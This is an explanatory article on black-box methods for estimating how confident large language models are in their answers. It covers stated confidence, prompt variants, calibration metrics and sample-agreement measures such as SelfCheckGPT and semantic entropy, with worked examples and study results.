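# Black-box confidence estimation in Jiahui Geng's survey: stated confidence and agreement between answers

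## What the survey covers and how a confidence score is judged

Confidence estimation gives a model's answer a score for how likely it is to be right. People use these scores to decide which answers to accept, check or discard. Scoring a classifier that sorts photographs into ten categories takes almost no extra work, because the classifier already computes a probability for every category. A large language model is harder to score because it writes its answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. Two answers in different words can also mean the same thing, so a low probability for one exact sentence may reflect only the many other ways of saying it. However, a user can ask a language model how sure it is and get a reply, which isn't possible with a photograph classifier.

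*A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reviews how researchers score language models' answers. It includes a short section on the common "black-box" case, in which the user has only the text that the model returns. Four of the six authors worked at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and two at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany. The first author, Jiahui Geng, studies AI agents and the safety, trustworthiness and alignment of language models, according to Linköping University's *Jiahui Geng* page. Elsewhere, the university also lists jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safety rules), the detection of hallucinations (fluent but false statements) and machine unlearning among Geng's research topics.

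Geng and coauthors posted the first version, *A Survey of Language Model Confidence Estimation and Calibration*, in November 2023. It had a full section on older models that only choose among fixed labels, and it sorted black-box methods into two groups. They revised the survey in March 2024 and published it that June at NAACL, the conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The published version narrows the subject to large language models and adds a third group of black-box methods.

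The published survey covers the basic concepts and measures, then methods for free-text answers, then methods for classification. It ends with applications, such as detecting hallucinations and declining to answer ambiguous questions, and with future directions. The black-box methods fill about one page. Geng and colleagues ran no experiments, so their limitations section says they "cannot offer empirical validation" of what they discuss. They add that they may have overlooked important work. Their claim that one family of methods has "proven effective in various tasks" rests entirely on the papers they cite, which used different models, questions and measures. They call for a broader common benchmark.

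### Black-box and white-box access

Geng and colleagues define black-box methods as those that assume access only to a model's generations, not to its internal activations or parameters. White-box methods assume access to the model's state at every position in the text. In their March 2024 revision, Geng and colleagues worded the black-box condition slightly differently, saying that all parameters are unknown during inference and only the generations are visible.

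Neither definition quite fits the common intermediate case in which a provider returns the probability of each token but hides the activations and parameters. The survey lists all methods that use token probabilities as white-box, so in practice its black-box methods work from text alone.

A Venn diagram in the survey shows three sources of information for black-box methods:

- **Linguistic confidence**, or verbalized confidence, is what the model states about its own certainty when someone asks, in words ("low", "high") or as a number ("85%").
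- **Consistency** is the degree to which several answers to the same question agree, in wording or in meaning.
- **A surrogate model** is a second model with visible token probabilities, which stands in for the hidden one. This is the group that the authors added after the first version.

The circles overlap, because researchers have combined the sources.

The survey does not list semantic entropy, probably the best-known measure of agreement in meaning, among the black-box methods. Semantic entropy measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings, and Geng and colleagues group it with the white-box methods that use token probabilities. This is correct for the original version, which Kuhn and colleagues published in 2023, because it adds up the probabilities of answers that share a meaning, and someone who sees only text doesn't have those probabilities. The classification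 depends on that step alone, since grouping the answers by meaning requires only their text. The survey's summary table may also confuse readers because it lists "semantic uncertainty", Kuhn and colleagues' name for their approach, beside SelfCheckGPT, a black-box method that checks sampled answers for agreement.

### What commercial models expose in late 2026

The distinction between white-box and black-box access matters more now than when the survey came out, because several of the strongest commercial models no longer provide token probabilities. Many also have a fixed temperature, the setting that controls how much sampled answers vary.

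OpenAI's programming interface still contains both settings. Its reference page, *Create chat completion*, describes an option that returns the log probability of each output token, with up to 20 likely alternatives at each position, and a temperature between 0 and 2. The page also warns that support differs by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove both settings from any request in which the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so the settings are never available for them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow the settings when reasoning is switched off, but the probabilities then belong to an answer written without reasoning, which may not be the answer the user wanted to check. The September 3 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms the restriction for GPT-6 Astra.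 The November 17 entry for the newer GPT-6.2 models mentions neither setting.

Anthropic also restricts temperature. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers must omit the setting, and some values produce an error. The guide's list of baseline settings does not include token probabilities. For the earlier Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock, developers must either set temperature to 1.0 or omit it, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page.

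In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced token probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI, in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. A developer, J_Kvt, later reported on Google's forum that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with two newer models (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return the probabilities, though a forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation.

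A user of GPT-6 Astra cannot apply any of the methods that the survey classes as white-box, including semantic entropy in its original form. The user can still ask the same question several times and compare the answers, but cannot control how much they vary.

### Ranking and calibration

Geng and colleagues distinguish two properties that a good confidence score might have, whatever its source.

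*Relative* confidence concerns ranking. Write $x$ for a question, $y$ for the correct answer and $\hat{y}$ for the model's answer. For any two questions $i$ and $j$, the ideal is

$$\text{conf}(x_i,\hat{y}_i) \le \text{conf}(x_j,\hat{y}_j) \iff P(\hat{y}_i = y_i \mid x_i) \le P(\hat{y}_j = y_j \mid x_j)$$

The answer with the higher score is more likely to be right. Only the order of the scores matters, so 0.02 and 0.01 rank two answers just as well as 0.9 and 0.1.

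*Absolute* confidence concerns the numbers themselves. Among all answers with confidence $q$, a share $q$ should be right:

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{conf}(x,\hat{y}) = q) = q$$

A model that meets this condition is well calibrated. Of the answers to which it gives 70%, about 70% are right.

Researchers cannot check the second equation directly, because confidence is continuous and few answers share exactly the same score. The usual approximation is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

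$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect.

For ranking, the common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Geng and colleagues name it without giving a formula, but it has a simple reading. Pair every right answer with every wrong one, and count the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. With $n_R$ right answers, $n_W$ wrong ones and confidence scores $c$,

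$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\,n_W} \sum_{r \in R} \sum_{w \in W} \left( \mathbf{1}[c_r > c_w] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_r = c_w] \right)$$

where $R$ and $W$ are the sets of right and wrong answers, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

A confidence score can be perfect on one measure and poor on the other. Suppose two models each answer 20 questions and get 12 right. Model A states 60% confidence every time. Model B states 95% on every right answer and 75% on every wrong one. With ten equal-width bins, the ECE is as follows.

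| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 95% | 12 | 100% | 0.05 | 12/20 × 0.05 = 0.03 |
| B | 75% | 8 | 0% | 0.75 | 8/20 × 0.75 = 0.30 |

Model A has an ECE of 0 and Model B has an ECE of 0.33. AUROC compares 12 × 8 = 96 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Model A gives both answers the same confidence in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Model B gives the right answer higher confidence in all 96 pairs, so its AUROC is 1.

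Which model is more useful depends on how the confidence score is used. Model B is better for filtering out wrong answers, since a cut-off at 85% keeps every right answer and drops every wrong one, while no cut-off on Model A separates them. But Model B misleads anyone who takes its scores at face value, because the answers it marks 75% are never right. An evaluator can correct this by using answers with known results to learn what 95% and 75% mean for this model, then relabelling the scores. Relabelling cannot help Model A, whose scores contain no information about which answers are wrong. A low ECE alone therefore doesn't show whether a model's scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

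Another weakness of ECE, as Geng and colleagues point out, is that it depends on the width of the bins. If the evaluator puts all 20 of Model B's answers into one wide bin, the average confidence is 87% and the accuracy 60%, so the ECE falls from 0.33 to 0.27 although no answer or score has changed. Researchers have proposed variants that choose the bins differently or treat each class separately. The first version of the survey, *A Survey of Language Model Confidence Estimation and Calibration*, also listed the Brier score, which the published version drops from its discussion of measures. The Brier score needs no bins, because it is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It rewards both calibration and separation, and lower is better. Model A scores 0.24 and Model B about 0.23, so Model B does slightly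 better despite its far worse ECE.

All these calculations assume that someone has marked each answer right or wrong. This is usually possible for a short factual question, but a paragraph may be right in some sentences and wrong in others. Geng and colleagues cite work that, for this reason, treats correctness as a distribution. They also give a version of ECE that checks the probability of each token, but it requires white-box access, so black-box studies have to compare one score per answer with that answer's correctness.

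Evaluators often draw calibration as a reliability diagram, which shows the confidence and accuracy of each bin as a point. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Overconfident bins fall below the diagonal if confidence is on the horizontal axis, as it is in many diagrams, and above it if confidence is on the vertical axis. For example, Model B's wrong answers have 75% confidence and zero accuracy, so with confidence on the horizontal axis, their point is on the bottom edge, below the diagonal. The published survey says that points above the diagonal show overconfidence in a plot of predicted probabilities against observed frequencies. This is correct if "against" has its usual meaning, which puts predicted probabilities on the vertical axis, but it can mislead readers of diagrams with the other layout. The survey's first version mistakenly made the same claim about a diagram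 with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical.

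## Asking the model how confident it is

Stated confidence needs only one answer and no special settings, so it works with models as restricted as GPT-6 Astra. A user can ask the model to give its confidence as a word or a number. Geng and colleagues note that a user can also look for hedges in the answer, such as "I don't know" or "most probably".

Hedges in a model's answer are a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, found that, apart from refusing outright, models rarely hedged unless the prompt asked them to. GPT-4 rated how confident other models' answers sounded, and the researchers corrected the ratings they disagreed with. For 5 of 11 models, answers rated 4 were right less often than answers rated 2. When the researchers asked the models to state their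 confidence from 0 to 10, the numbers matched accuracy considerably better.

Confidence expressed in words has to be converted into a probability before its calibration can be measured. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT choose among phrases from "almost certain" to "almost no chance" and tried two conversions. One used the probabilities that 123 people in a social media survey attached to each phrase. The other used ChatGPT's actual accuracy with each phrase on a separate set of questions. On SciQ, a collection of science exam questions, the ECE was 0.166 with the survey probabilities and 0.064 with the measured accuracies, so a good part of the error came from the conversion. Percentages need no conversion. Tian and colleagues concluded that numbers work as well as words or better, although on SciQ a single percentage had an ECE of 0.234, worse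 than either conversion.

### Five ways to word the question

Geng and colleagues take most of their account of prompting from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which compared five prompts. All five defined confidence as how likely the model thought its answer was to be true.

| Prompt | What the user asks for | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | An answer and a confidence | (baseline) |
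| Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning, then an answer and a confidence | Understanding a problem better may make it easier to judge one's certainty |
| Self-probing | In a fresh session, the chance that a given answer is correct | People often spot other people's mistakes more easily than their own |
| Multi-step | A confidence for every reasoning step | A doubtful step may show up |
| Top-K | Several best guesses, each with a probability | Other answers come into view |

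For the multi-step prompt, Xiong and colleagues multiplied the confidences $C_i$ of the $n$ steps:

$$C_{\text{multi-step}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} C_i$$

The product of the step confidences can never exceed the lowest of them, because none is larger than 1, and it usually falls well below it. Five steps at 95% give about 77%, and ten give about 60%. If each number is the chance that a step is right given that the earlier ones were, the product is the chance that every step is right. This is stricter than requiring a correct final answer, because a model can make a mistake in one step and still pick the correct option. The product also depends on how many steps the model uses, since a solution in ten steps gets a lower score than the same solution in five. Multiplication therefore lowers inflated confidence partly through arithmetic, whether or not the model has noticed a weak step.

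With the Top-K prompt, the model gives several guesses and a probability for each. Only one of several conflicting answers can be right, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 100%, and any probability the model gives its second guess leaves less for the first.

### How overconfident the models were

Geng and colleagues give no figures for the accuracy of stated confidence. They write that prompts can elicit it, "but in practice, a mismatch between these has been observed", and leave unclear what "these" are. The first version, *A Survey of Language Model Confidence Estimation and Calibration*, is clearer. It presents stated confidence as a possible supplement to scores such as token probabilities, then reports a mismatch between the two. So the remark is about disagreement between two confidence scores, which does not show that either is wrong. As evidence, the published version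 cites Lin and colleagues' work on fine-tuning and a survey by Yang Liu and colleagues (not the Liu of the study of hedges). The first version also cited Xiong and colleagues, who give figures on overconfidence.

Xiong and colleagues tested the plain prompt on five models and eight datasets covering arithmetic, common sense, dates, counting, law and business ethics. Most stated confidence values fell between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of 5, and accuracy was much lower. The researchers suggest the models may be imitating how people talk about confidence. The averages over the eight datasets were as follows:

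| Model | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

Calibration error fell by about two thirds from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones improved far less. Even GPT-4 was closer to guessing than to perfect separation.

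One measure can also improve while the other gets worse, as happened with GPT-4 on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. With the plain prompt, its ECE was 0.310 and its AUROC 0.810, so its stated confidence was far too high but separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE fell to 0.064, the share of wrong answers, but its AUROC must have been 0.5 because the confidence never varied. Reasoning made the answers much more accurate, but the stated confidence could no longer help a user find the remaining mistakes.

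### Whether better prompts help

According to Geng and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning, Top-K and the multi-step prompt can improve the calibration of stated confidence. Xiong and colleagues' results broadly support this, but the gains were smaller for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, and no prompt was best on every dataset. Top-K did best overall on GPT-3.5, while self-probing, which Geng and colleagues do not mention, had the most consistent advantage on GPT-4. Average AUROC stayed close to chance. Xiong and colleagues also found that prompts such as step-by-step reasoning reduced the calibration error mainly by raising accuracy, while the models' stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100%.

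Tian and colleagues ran a similar comparison on questions of fact. They took 1,000 questions each from SciQ and TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and all 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. ChatGPT's calibration errors with different prompts were:

| Prompt | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
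| One guess with a probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| One guess, probability in the next turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Reasoning and one guess, probability in the next turn | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |

Asking for four guesses cut the error on SciQ by almost three quarters. GPT-4's error fell about as much, from 0.201 to 0.056. But Claude 1's error on TriviaQA rose slightly, from 0.049 to 0.075.

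Asking ChatGPT for four guesses instead of one did little to help its stated confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues measured how accuracy changes as a user keeps only the more confident answers, with 1 as the best score. The score rose only from 0.744 to 0.763 on SciQ and fell from 0.545 to 0.455 on TruthfulQA. Rescaling the single-guess probabilities lowered the calibration error on SciQ to 0.084, most of the way to the error with four guesses. This suggests that the extra guesses help largely by lowering the stated probabilities.

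Tian and colleagues concluded that step-by-step reasoning does not improve the calibration of stated confidence, but their data are slightly more mixed. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows of the table, which differ only in the reasoning. With reasoning, the error is a little lower on all three datasets before rescaling but higher on all three after it. Both methods also do worse than asking for the answer and the probability in one reply.

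Geng and colleagues say that reasoning helps, based on Xiong and colleagues' study. They cite Tian and colleagues for Top-K but do not mention that the two studies disagree about reasoning. The studies probably disagree because they used different questions. Working through an arithmetic problem often corrects a wrong answer, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, but a model can seldom deduce a fact it never learned. The case for asking for several guesses is stronger because both studies found that it helps.

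### Training and rescaling

Instead of only changing the prompt, researchers can fine-tune the model, that is, train it further, to state its confidence more accurately. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) did this with GPT-3 and arithmetic in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. They divided the questions into types, measured how often GPT-3 got each type right, and used that share as the target confidence for every answer of that type. If GPT-3 solved 30% of subtractions with a certain number of digits, each of its answers to those subtractions got the label 30%, whether it was right or wrong. Geng and colleagues mistakenly describe these training data as "human-labeled".

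They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 additions and subtractions, then tested it on other kinds of question. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.374 for the probability of the answer's tokens and 0.341 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, token probability did better, scoring 0.104 against 0.155 for stated confidence and 0.153 for the constant guess. This is an example of the "mismatch" in the survey.

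According to Geng and colleagues, Mielke and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Conversational Agents' Overconfidence Through Linguistic Calibration*, trained a separate calibrator to estimate whether a chatbot's answer was right, and fine-tuned the chatbot so that they could control how confident it sounded. Xiong and colleagues point out that the calibrator depends on the model's internal representations, which users of commercial models cannot see.

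Lin and colleagues' method is somewhat more accessible, since they fine-tuned GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface. But it requires a provider that offers fine-tuning for the model, and thousands of answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Fine-tuning may not be necessary, since GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated when Lin and colleagues instead put 50 labelled examples in the prompt.

Users can also correct the numbers after the model has stated them. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, asked models for a probability $p_i$ for each of $K$ possible labels and adjusted it with a single number $\tau$, which they chose using examples with known answers:

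$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

A $\tau$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With two labels and $\tau = 2$, 95% becomes about 81%. On a task with 60 labels, this reduced calibration error from 0.145 to 0.072 for Claude 2 and from 0.111 to 0.078 for Claude 3 Sonnet.

Lin and colleagues thought that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, would be more principled than their own method if the reward came from a proper scoring rule. This is a score that is best, on average, when the stated probability is the true one. The Brier score is an example. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $c$, the expected penalty is

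$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c = p$. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.40 for stating 100% and 0.24 for stating 60%. A reward for correct answers alone does not depend on $c$, so it does not encourage the model to state its confidence accurately.

### Stated confidence in 2026

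The models in these studies are now several generations old. Newer models do better, but how much better depends heavily on how hard the questions are.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard material, such as logic questions from the American law school admission test, and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. People show the same pattern. One explanation is that confidence is only loosely related to accuracy, so it drops less than accuracy when questions get harder.

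Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current minimum age, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. This varied the difficulty while keeping the task the same. Official US life tables supplied the true probabilities. For the one-year range, the models stated 34.2% on average when the true figure was 9.6%.

Models sold as "reasoning" models were much better calibrated on this task than ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Higher accuracy cannot explain much of this gap, because the two groups' guesses were almost equally accurate (54.2% and 52.8%). The reasoning models stated lower confidence, 53.5% on average against 66.5%, and used round numbers less often. This differs from what Xiong and colleagues saw when they prompted older models to reason. Michael and colleagues also asked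 the chat models to think step by step, so the prompt alone does not explain the gap. The reasoning models may have other advantages, though, such as being newer or larger.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts that a model could not know. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, and nearly all of its stated confidence values were near 25% or above 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range,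 and its more confident answers were right more often.

GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so part of any difference between models may come from better answers rather than better judgement of them.

The best two models on that test look much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Scale Labs calculates their calibration error from their stated confidence. This measure is similar to ECE, but it squares the gaps, averages them, and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. The wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's results as of February 18, 2026. For comparison, the last column below adds roughly what each model's calibration error would have been if it had claimed 100% confidence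 on every question.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 94% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate of these models, but it was only slightly better calibrated than if it had claimed to be certain of every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro were better calibrated by about 20 percentage points but still badly overconfident. Some of this overconfidence may come from errors in the exam, because a model that is confident and right looks overconfident when the official answer is wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the official answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could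 be wrong.

Accuracy on *Humanity's Last Exam* has risen since February, and Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%. At that accuracy, even a model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of about 45%, lower than any in the table.

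## Sampling several answers and measuring their agreement

Stated confidence is often too high on hard questions, but a user can also sample several answers to the same question, compare their meanings, and turn the amount of agreement into a score. According to Geng and colleagues, these methods assume that a model's answers vary more when it is less confident.

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) uses the example question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?" Suppose a user asks a model this question ten times and gets ten differently worded answers, such as "Olympia" and "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece". Six mean Olympia, three mean Corinth and one means Athens. The simplest score is the share of answers with the most common meaning, here 0.6. Without calibration, this score does not mean that Olympia has a 60% chance of being right.

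### SelfCheckGPT

Two versions of a longer text may agree on some claims and differ on others, so *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores each sentence separately. It takes one main response from the model at temperature zero, samples $N$ more responses to the same request at temperature 1, and compares every sentence of the main response with every sample. A score near 0 means that the samples support the sentence, and a score near 1 suggests that it is made up.

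The researchers tried five ways of comparing. The two best use a language model as a judge of meaning. In the entailment version, a small entailment model reads sample $S_n$ and sentence $r_i$ and produces a raw score $z_e$ for "follows from" and $z_c$ for "contradicts". The sentence's score is the average probability of contradiction:

$$P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S_n) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e} + e^{z_c}}, \qquad \text{score}_{\text{entail}}(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S_n)$$

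The formula leaves out the third possible verdict, "neutral", so a sample that never mentions the claim still counts for or against it.

In the prompt version, a large language model answers whether the sample supports the sentence. The value $x_i^n$ is 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for any other reply:

$$\text{score}_{\text{prompt}}(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

If the main response names Olympia and the samples are the ten answers above, four of the samples do not support it, so the score is 0.4.

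For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and annotators labelled 73% of the 1,908 sentences inaccurate. Each passage had 20 samples. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) for finding inaccurate sentences. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are inaccurate, and recall is the share of inaccurate sentences that the method flags. Guessing scores 73, the percentage of sentences that were inaccurate. The last column gives the correlation between the average score of a passage and the human labels, where 100 is perfect.

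| Method | How it compares | AUC-PR | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | (baseline) | 73.0 | – |
| GPT-3's token probabilities | Takes the least likely token in the sentence; needs no samples | 87.5 | 57.8 |
| BERTScore | Finds the most similar sentence in each sample | 82.0 | 58.2 |
| Question answering | Writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers | 84.3 | 61.1 |
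| N-gram | Finds the word in the sentence that is rarest in the samples | 85.6 | 64.7 |
| Entailment | Estimates whether each sample contradicts the sentence | 92.5 | 74.1 |
| Prompt | Asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence | 93.4 | 78.3 |

The entailment and prompt versions were clearly better than GPT-3's own token probabilities at finding inaccurate sentences, while the other three were worse. All the scores look better than they should because the baseline is high. Manakul and colleagues also tested a harder task, finding seriously wrong sentences in passages that were not entirely invented. Guessing scored 29.7, the entailment version 45.2 and the prompt version 53.2.

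Geng and colleagues' summary table describes the studies it lists as tests on question answering, but SelfCheckGPT was tested on biographies. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) later extended the evidence with a second dataset of more varied requests. On that dataset, the prompt version scored 46.9, compared with 21.7 for guessing.

Sawczyn and colleagues also dealt with sentences that mix true and false claims. They split each response into single facts, such as "Robert Smith, member of, The Cure", and checked each fact against the samples. This method scored 93.4 at finding false facts in the GPT-3 passages, compared with 86.2 for SelfCheckGPT, which has to give every fact in a sentence the same score. SelfCheckGPT was still slightly better at finding false sentences. Checking single facts helped most with corrections. When GPT-4o tried to correct the passages without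 help, 23% of the sentences were accurate afterwards. The figure rose to 25% when it was given a list of suspect sentences and 31% when it was given a list of suspect facts.

### The similarity matrix

SelfCheckGPT compares samples with one main response. Zhen Lin and colleagues compared every answer with every other answer. For $m$ answers, this gives a matrix of similarities $w_{jk}$ between 0 and 1. A similarity can be the word overlap between two answers or an entailment model's probability that one follows from the other, averaged over both directions. Lin and colleagues tested four measures that turn the matrix into a score.

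The **number of meanings** is the number of groups the answers form. Two answers belong to the same group if the entailment model gives entailment a higher probability than contradiction in both directions. The Zeus example has three meanings.

The **graph Laplacian eigenvalues** give a count that need not be a whole number. This is useful because answers such as "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same nor unrelated. The method treats answers as points in a network, with similarities as the strength of the links. With $D$ as the diagonal matrix of each answer's total similarity to all the answers, including itself, the Laplacian and the score are

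$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}, \qquad U_{\text{eig}} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k)$$

where $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $L$. Each fully separate group contributes one eigenvalue of 0, which adds 1 to the sum. With all-or-nothing similarity (1 for the same meaning, 0 otherwise), the Zeus example therefore scores exactly 3. Partial similarity gives values in between. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.33 meanings.

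The **degree** of an answer is its entry $D_{jj}$ in that diagonal matrix. The uncertainty is the average dissimilarity between answers:

$$U_{\text{deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j=1}^{m} D_{jj}, \qquad C_{\text{deg}}(j) = \frac{D_{jj}}{m}$$

With all-or-nothing similarity, each Olympia answer has degree 6, each Corinth answer 3 and the Athens answer 1. The degrees add up to 6 × 6 + 3 × 3 + 1 = 46, so the uncertainty is 1 − 46/100 = 0.54.

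**Eccentricity** places each answer in a space where similar answers lie close together, using the Laplacian's eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Answers far from the centre get low confidence. In the Zeus example, Olympia is 0.26 from the centre, Corinth is 0.48 and Athens is 0.95.

Lin and colleagues use degree and eccentricity to compute two kinds of score each, *uncertainty* for the question as a whole and *confidence* for each answer. For the Zeus question, the degree uncertainty is 0.54, while the degree confidence is 0.6 for an Olympia answer and 0.1 for the Athens answer. Uncertainty can help a user decide whether to skip a question, and confidence can also help them choose among the answers. Geng and colleagues call confidence and uncertainty two facets of one principle and do not mention this distinction when they describe the method.

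Lin and colleagues tested OPT, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5 on three question sets, with 20 answers per question. GPT-3.5 graded the answers. LLaMA's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 62% to about 90% when they kept only the half of the questions on which it was least uncertain by the degree measure. Three answers per question were enough for a large improvement. The choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice among eigenvalues, degree and eccentricity, and entailment worked best. Checking only for contradictions can fail because unrelated answers may not contradict each other. When asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, one model gave answers that included "a large flock of birds" and the start of the farming season, yet the contradiction-based uncertainty score was still low.

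The LLaMA result is a favourable case. LLaMA's accuracy on TriviaQA, averaged over all possible cut-offs, was 61% with random selection, 85% with the degree measure and 87% with perfect selection. For GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, accuracy was 63% with random selection, about 75% with an entailment-based measure and 91% with perfect selection, so selecting by agreement achieved less than half of the possible gain.

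### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how widely probability spreads over different outcomes. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, applied it to meanings instead of wordings. They sampled answers and put two in the same group $c$ if each followed from the other, given the question. They then added up the probabilities of the answers $s$ in each group:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

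The probabilities $p(s \mid x)$ come from the tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a "discrete" form that needs only text. It replaces each group's probability with its share of the samples. For the Zeus example, the result in nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

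Without grouping, the ten different wordings would each have a share of 0.1 and the entropy would be $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, the highest possible value for ten answers. Grouping removes the part of the variation that comes from wording alone.

The two papers also estimate the entropy differently. Kuhn and colleagues averaged $-\ln p(c \mid x)$ over the observed meanings with equal weight, whereas Farquhar and colleagues weighted each meaning by its probability. In the Zeus example, Kuhn's method would give 1.34 and Farquhar's gives 0.90, so scores from the two versions are not interchangeable.

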